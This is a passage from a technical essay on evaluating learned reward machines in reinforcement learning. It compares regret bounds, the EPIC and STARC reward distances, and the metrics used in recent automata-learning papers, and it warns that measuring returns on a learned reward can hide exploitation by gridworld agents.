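Regret also doesn't show the direction of the error, but we can find that by looking for the policies on which the two machines disagree most. Let A be the largest value of Ĵ(π) − J(π) over all policies, and B the largest value of J(π) − Ĵ(π). A measures how far the learned machine can overstate a policy's return, and B how far it can understate it. Then

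J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ A + B.

This holds because J(π*) exceeds Ĵ(π*) by at most B, Ĵ(π*) is no higher than Ĵ(π̂), and Ĵ(π̂) exceeds J(π̂) by at most A. The table gives the values for three machines from earlier examples.

| Learned machine | A | B | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| ignores decorations | 0.478 | 0 | 0.314 |
| rejects mail | 0 | 0.478 | 0.164 |
| accepts any office visit | 0.729 | 0 | 0.478 |

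A and B distinguish the two kinds of error, as precision and recall do, but they also account for distances, discounting and what the environment allows. A researcher can estimate each with ordinary reinforcement learning by rewarding an agent at every step for the difference between the two machines' outputs. The agent has to track the states of both machines. A program can calculate A and B exactly in a small gridworld. In a large environment, the agent may not find the worst policy, so its estimates would be lower bounds on A and B, and the sum of those estimates might not bound the regret.

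### Distances between reward functions

Training agents is expensive, so some researchers compare reward functions without training any. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) proposes a distance called EPIC. The calculation has two steps. It first puts each reward function into a standard form that removes potential shaping, a type of extra reward for progress that doesn't change which policy is best. It then computes the Pearson distance between the two standard forms,

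√((1 − ρ) / 2),

where ρ is their correlation. The distance is 0 for a perfect correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation, and 1 for exact opposites.

EPIC ignores differences that don't affect the best policy. A machine that rewards a delivery with 5 instead of 1 is at distance 0 from the intended machine, and so is one that adds suitable progress rewards. Precision, by contrast, would count each positive progress reward as a false positive.

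Measuring the distance between reward functions has two drawbacks for learned machines. The distance is symmetric, so it can't show whether a machine gives too much or too little reward. The reward must also depend on a state, an action and the next state, so comparing two machines requires combined states that track both. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) points out that an exact calculation needs every transition, which is feasible only in small environments.

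A short distance doesn't guarantee low regret either. *STARC* (2023) calls a metric sound if a short distance always limits regret relative to the range of possible returns, and proves that no metric of EPIC's type is sound. The problem comes from transitions that never happen. For example, a reward function and its exact opposite rank all policies in opposite orders. Adding the same large rewards to both for moves that the environment doesn't permit, such as jumping across the office, leaves those rankings unchanged but makes the two functions strongly correlated. If the shared part has 99 times the variance of the rest in standard form and is uncorrelated with it, the correlation ρ between the two functions is 0.98 and the distance is only 0.1.

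This matters for reward machines because many combinations of a cell and two machine states can never occur. An EPIC calculation that includes them could make a dangerous machine look close to the intended one. *STARC* proves a weaker bound on regret for metrics like EPIC and proposes alternatives that take the environment's transitions into account. For small benchmark tasks, calculating A and B seems more informative than either kind of distance.

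### What papers from 2025 and 2026 report

Recent work on learning automata measures success in several ways, which makes the results hard to compare. *Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata via Q-Learning* (2025) reports accuracy, the percentage of words in a labelled sample that the automaton classifies correctly. The coffee automaton that accepts any office visit would correctly classify 1,014 of the 1,024 possible words of length 10, an accuracy of 99%.

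That paper's training reward also favours over-generalisation. The part that depends on the learned automaton gives r for correctly accepting a word, 0 for correctly rejecting one, and −r/2 for either kind of mistake. If a word has a probability p of being valid, accepting it earns pr − (1 − p)r/2 on average and rejecting it earns −pr/2, so accepting is better whenever p is above 0.25. This part is a smaller share of the total reward, so its effect may be slight, but an accuracy score wouldn't reveal it.

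*Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) focuses on speed. It compares its method with Abate and colleagues' method and an integer-programming method on grids of up to 5 by 5 cells with three to five task phases. It records how long each method takes and whether it infers the correct automaton. Exact correctness is a clear standard, but it doesn't distinguish harmless mistakes from dangerous ones in the runs that fail.

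Methods that learn from an expert's policy are held to a less strict standard. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) aims to recover the machine only up to an equivalence class, and Shehab and colleagues also look for a machine that leads to the same policy. This is reasonable if the agent stays in the same environment.

*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026) checks both the automaton and the agent. Its automaton predicts a permanent change in how the environment behaves instead of a reward. In one task, a patient's symptoms begin to decline after the agent visits gene sites 1, 2, 1 and 4 in that order. Agents with the learned automaton performed as well as agents that knew the true cause from the start, while plain Q-learning failed to trigger the change in 58% of its evaluation episodes.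 In a traffic task, the learned automata agreed with the true one on every history that could occur before the episode ended, and differed only on histories that could not. Reward-machine papers could use the same comparison to show which errors can affect an agent.

Parac and colleagues mainly measure agents' performance, comparing agents that use learned machines with agents that use a handwritten one, which they describe as an upper bound. They also use a cross-entropy error, which measures how well the machine predicts the outcomes of the agent's own episodes, so it gives little weight to sequences that the agent avoids.

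Matching the handwritten machine's return is good evidence that the learned machine works for training in those layouts, but the learned machine can still over- or under-generalise. If the shortest route that avoids the decorations is also the shortest route overall, a machine that ignores decorations gives the same return as the intended one. A machine that accepts only coffee before mail also gives the same return if the shortest route reaches the coffee first. A higher return doesn't prove that a machine is better either, since the learned machine outperformed the correct one in one of Parac and colleagues' noisy tests.

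The result can be even more misleading if the return is calculated from the learned machine's rewards. In the office example from the first section, an agent that tramples a decoration appears to earn 0.478, while one that uses the intended machine and takes the detour earns 0.314. Exploitation would look like a 52% improvement on a training graph. Researchers can avoid this by scoring every agent on the intended reward and by testing layouts where the two machines are likely to give different rewards.

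Checking the learned machines directly would often take little extra work. For example, Parac and colleagues have published their learned machines along with the raw results. Other researchers could compare each learned machine with the handwritten one and find the shortest example of over-generalisation and of under-generalisation, without retraining any agents.
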